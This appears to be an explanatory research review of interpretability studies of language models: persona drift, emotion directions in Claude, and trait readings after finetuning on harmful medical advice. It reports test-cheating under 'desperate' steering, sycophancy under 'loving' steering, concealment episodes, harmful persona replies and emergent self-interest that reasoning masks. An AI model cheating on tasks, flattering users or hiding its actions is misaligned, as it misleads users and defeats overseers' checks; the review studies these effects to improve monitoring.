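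Next, other language models played the user in 100 conversations in each of four areas, with up to 15 turns per conversation. Coding and writing conversations stayed near the assistant end of the axis, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved well away from it. This happened in all three models tested and with each of three simulators, so one simulator's quirks probably don't explain the result, but all three simulators may be unrealistic in the same ways.

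To find out what changed the readings, the team converted 15,000 user messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and used these to predict the position of the next reply. The latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position changed from the previous reply. Requests for defined tasks, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model reflect on its own workings, and requests to write in a particular voice moved it away.

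If the latest message largely determines the model's position, some of the movement the team calls "persona drift" is a mix change within a single conversation. For that part, the user's messages become more emotional and the model responds to each as it would have at the start, rather than gradually slipping out of character as the name suggests. The 10% figure is compatible with this, because neighbouring messages in a chat tend to be alike and it is hard to predict the size of a change from a single message. The figure doesn't prove it, though, since the prediction left out the earlier replies. Sending a late message from a therapy-like conversation in a new chat would show how much the earlier turns matter.

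A model's position on the axis is moderately correlated with its behaviour. The team combined the 275 role prompts with ten unrelated questions to produce 2,750 opening exchanges, then followed each with harmful requests. The correlation between the position of the opening reply and the rate of harmful replies afterwards was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies. Further away, the rate depended on the role. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

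A low reading therefore means that the model has left its usual character, but it doesn't show which character the model has taken on. The model has not necessarily become colder. In one test conversation, Qwen moved away from the assistant end while telling an isolated user "I will be with you forever".

The team then replayed that conversation with the same user messages but prevented the projection from falling below a minimum, τ. Whenever h · v is less than τ, the software replaces h with

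h + (τ − h · v)v

In the earlier example, a minimum of 3 would move the reply at (2, 1) to (2.6, 1.8) and raise its projection from 2 to 3. With a minimum applied, Qwen still offered support but encouraged the user to seek contact with other people. The method also cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a harmful persona, with no loss on tests of ability. The team chose the best of many settings using those same tests, so the benefit may be somewhat overstated. The replay is still good evidence that the position affects the replies, because the user's messages were identical.

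### Manner or topic

Therapy-like conversations differ from coding conversations in both topic and manner, and the projection may respond to both. On 18,777 replies to real users, the main directions that separate the roles accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in the models' activations. The team thinks the rest probably reflects content and grammar. Asking every role the same questions removes some differences in topic but not all of them, since a model playing a ghost, for example, presumably mentions death more often than one playing an analyst.

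A researcher can separate topic from manner by pairing each topic with each manner. Suppose the first of the two activations varies with topic and the second with warmth. With the direction (0.6, 0.8), four kinds of reply would score as follows.

| Topic | Plain reply | Warm reply |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | (1, 0.5) scores 1.0 | (1, 3) scores 3.0 |
| Bereavement | (6, 0.5) scores 4.0 | (6, 3) scores 6.0 |

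Warmth adds two points to the reading and bereavement adds three, so a plain reply about bereavement scores higher on "warmth" than a warm reply about spreadsheets. If users wrote about bereavement more often, the average reading would rise even if every reply stayed plain. Finding the direction from pairs of replies that share a topic fixes this. Subtracting the plain bereavement reply from the warm bereavement reply gives (0, 2.5), which points only along the second number, so the topic no longer affects the score.

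A real model does not use one number for topic and another for manner, so the new direction may still mix the two. The researcher should test it on topics that were not used to find it.

### Emotion readings in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for emotion directions in the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write stories about characters who feel that emotion, with 12 stories on each of the same 100 topics. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions, so differences between topics largely cancel. They also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text, because unrelated features had sometimes affected the readings. They stress that the results do not imply that Claude feels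 anything.

Even when topics are balanced, a reading may reflect vocabulary. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tried a much simpler method on new stories written to the same plan. It gave each word a list of numbers that is the same in every sentence, then averaged the lists over each story. On topics absent from its training data, this method scored a story with the target emotion above one with another emotion in 84% to 88% of random pairs. A reading's ability to tell sad stories from happy ones is therefore weak evidence that it captures more than the words.

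Matched prompts give better evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues varied only the dose in a message where a cheerful user reports taking Tylenol and asks for more, raising it from 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg. The "terrified" reading was higher for the dangerous dose in the model's later layers, especially just before the reply. Since only the dose changed, vocabulary can't explain much of that difference.

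When measuring tone, it matters where in the conversation the reading is taken. For eight messages where the user's mood differed from the expected mood of the reply, the team took readings at the end of the user's message, just before the reply, and across the reply's first 20 tokens. The readings during the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with those just before it and 0.59 with those at the end of the user's message. Researchers who want to measure the chatbot's tone should therefore not take the reading from the user's words. But these correlations only compare the model's internal readings with each other. Testing how well the readings predict the tone that readers perceive would require people to rate the replies, and would need more than eight messages.

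The readings also change from phrase to phrase. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a signal that represents a speaker's emotion throughout a conversation, but did not find a convincing one. The average over a conversation summarizes many brief readings, and there isn't enough evidence to call it the chatbot's mood.

Researchers can also use these readings to compare two versions of a model on the same input. The team gave identical prompts to Sonnet 4.5 before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. "Playful" and "enthusiastic" readings fell, while "reflective" and "gloomy" ones rose. The shifts on neutral prompts correlated at 0.90 with those on emotionally charged prompts, so the training seems to have changed the readings generally, not only for users in distress.

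Steering showed that the directions affect stance as well as tone. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" direction made Claude more sycophantic, and subtracting it made Claude less sycophantic but harsher. In one example, Claude without steering politely disagreed with a user who believed that their paintings predicted disasters. With "loving" added, it called the paintings "a profound gift", and with "loving" subtracted, it rejected the belief more bluntly. A developer who uses steering to adjust a model's tone may therefore also change its stance.

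An internal change can also affect behaviour without affecting tone. In programming tasks that Claude could not complete honestly, moving from strong steering against "desperate" to strong steering towards it raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to 70%. The team found no clear sign of desperation in the text of one example, so a judge that scored only its tone would have found nothing unusual.

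*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) questions whether "desperate" is the right name for the reading. In Anthropic's account of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the reading rose when the model had no workable option and fell when it found one, even if that option was cheating. Peiris suggests that the reading may track the situation, which people happen to describe in emotional language. To test this, Peiris proposes taking emotion readings during episodes in which the model concealed its actions. Anthropic had reported only other internal measures for those episodes. If the emotion readings stayed flat while the other measures showed concealment, the emotion directions would be missing part of what drives behaviour.

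The same doubt applies to measurements of warmth. A high "loving" reading before a reply to a bereaved user could mean that a warm reply is coming, or it could only reflect the death mentioned in the user's message. To check, a researcher could send the same message under two system prompts, one asking for a warm reply and the other for a plain reply. If the replies differed in warmth but the readings hardly did, the reading would be a poor measure of tone.

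### When the readings and the answers disagree

Kaplan compared internal readings with answers in the copies of Qwen and Llama he had trained on varying shares of harmful medical advice. He took the readings with code from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), which finds directions for seven traits, and averaged them over 115 prompts with reasoning off. Power-seeking is the trait closest to his test of self-interest. The table shows each change in Qwen's readings as a percentage of the change at 100% harmful advice. Both rows of answers show changes as a percentage of the change in self-interest scores at 100% harmful advice with reasoning off.

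| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal power-seeking reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |
| Answers, reasoning off | 11% | 35% | 71% | 84% | 100% |
| Answers, reasoning on | 0% | 2% | 3% | 20% | 28% |

With reasoning off, the answers followed the readings closely. On new medical questions, the copy trained on 75% harmful advice gave harmful answers 42% of the time with reasoning off and 2% of the time with it on.

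Kaplan reports that the reading and the self-interest answers agreed in Llama, which does not reason before answering. Both moved in the same direction, but at different rates. At 75% harmful advice, the reading had reached 94% of its full shift and the self-interest answers had reached 61%.

A small amount of reasoning before the answer hid most of the change in Qwen. At 75% harmful advice, the self-interest score fell by 21 points with no reasoning and by 5 points with at most 256 tokens of reasoning. In a separate run, Kaplan replaced the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated sentence. The score then fell by 15 points, compared with 23 when nothing came before the answer, though that difference is less certain. The written reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so the model was not writing harmful plans in its reasoning and then concealing them in its answers.

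One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how Qwen answers directly. Another is that reasoning restores the effects of the original safety training. Kaplan suggests testing the first explanation by including reasoning in the training examples. If the explanation is correct, the hiding should disappear.

A large shift in a trait reading shows that training changed the model, but not that the named trait changed. For example, training Qwen on correct medical advice moved its power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful content then moved it, although its answers did not become more self-interested. Kaplan therefore compared each copy with one trained only on correct advice. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* likewise cautions against treating its seven traits as separate measures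 of behaviour.

Chance in training adds further uncertainty. Two copies trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by 16% of the full shift in power-seeking, so the 20% reading at the lowest dose is hardly distinguishable from noise. Using different test prompts changed the readings by only 1% to 3%, so an error bar based on the prompts alone would be much too narrow.

Any behavioural measurement should therefore state whether reasoning was on and how long it could run. Kaplan tested dispositions in two small models, and warmth may respond differently to reasoning. But a tester who measures warmth with reasoning on in March and off in April can't attribute a difference to an update. In a product with a router, the setting may also vary between input types. *The Assistant Axis* switched Qwen's reasoning off, so its results don't show whether the drift would affect Qwen's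 replies as much with reasoning on.

Outside researchers can't take any of these readings from a closed product, because the app and the API return text, not activations. They also can't use a direction found in an open model, because activations are arranged differently in each model. Anthropic's researchers could study Claude because their company runs it. The three models in *The Assistant Axis* were open, and none was among the most capable of its time. Kaplan argues that outsiders can learn much of what the readings show by testing with reasoning off, but this works only where the product lets them turn it off.
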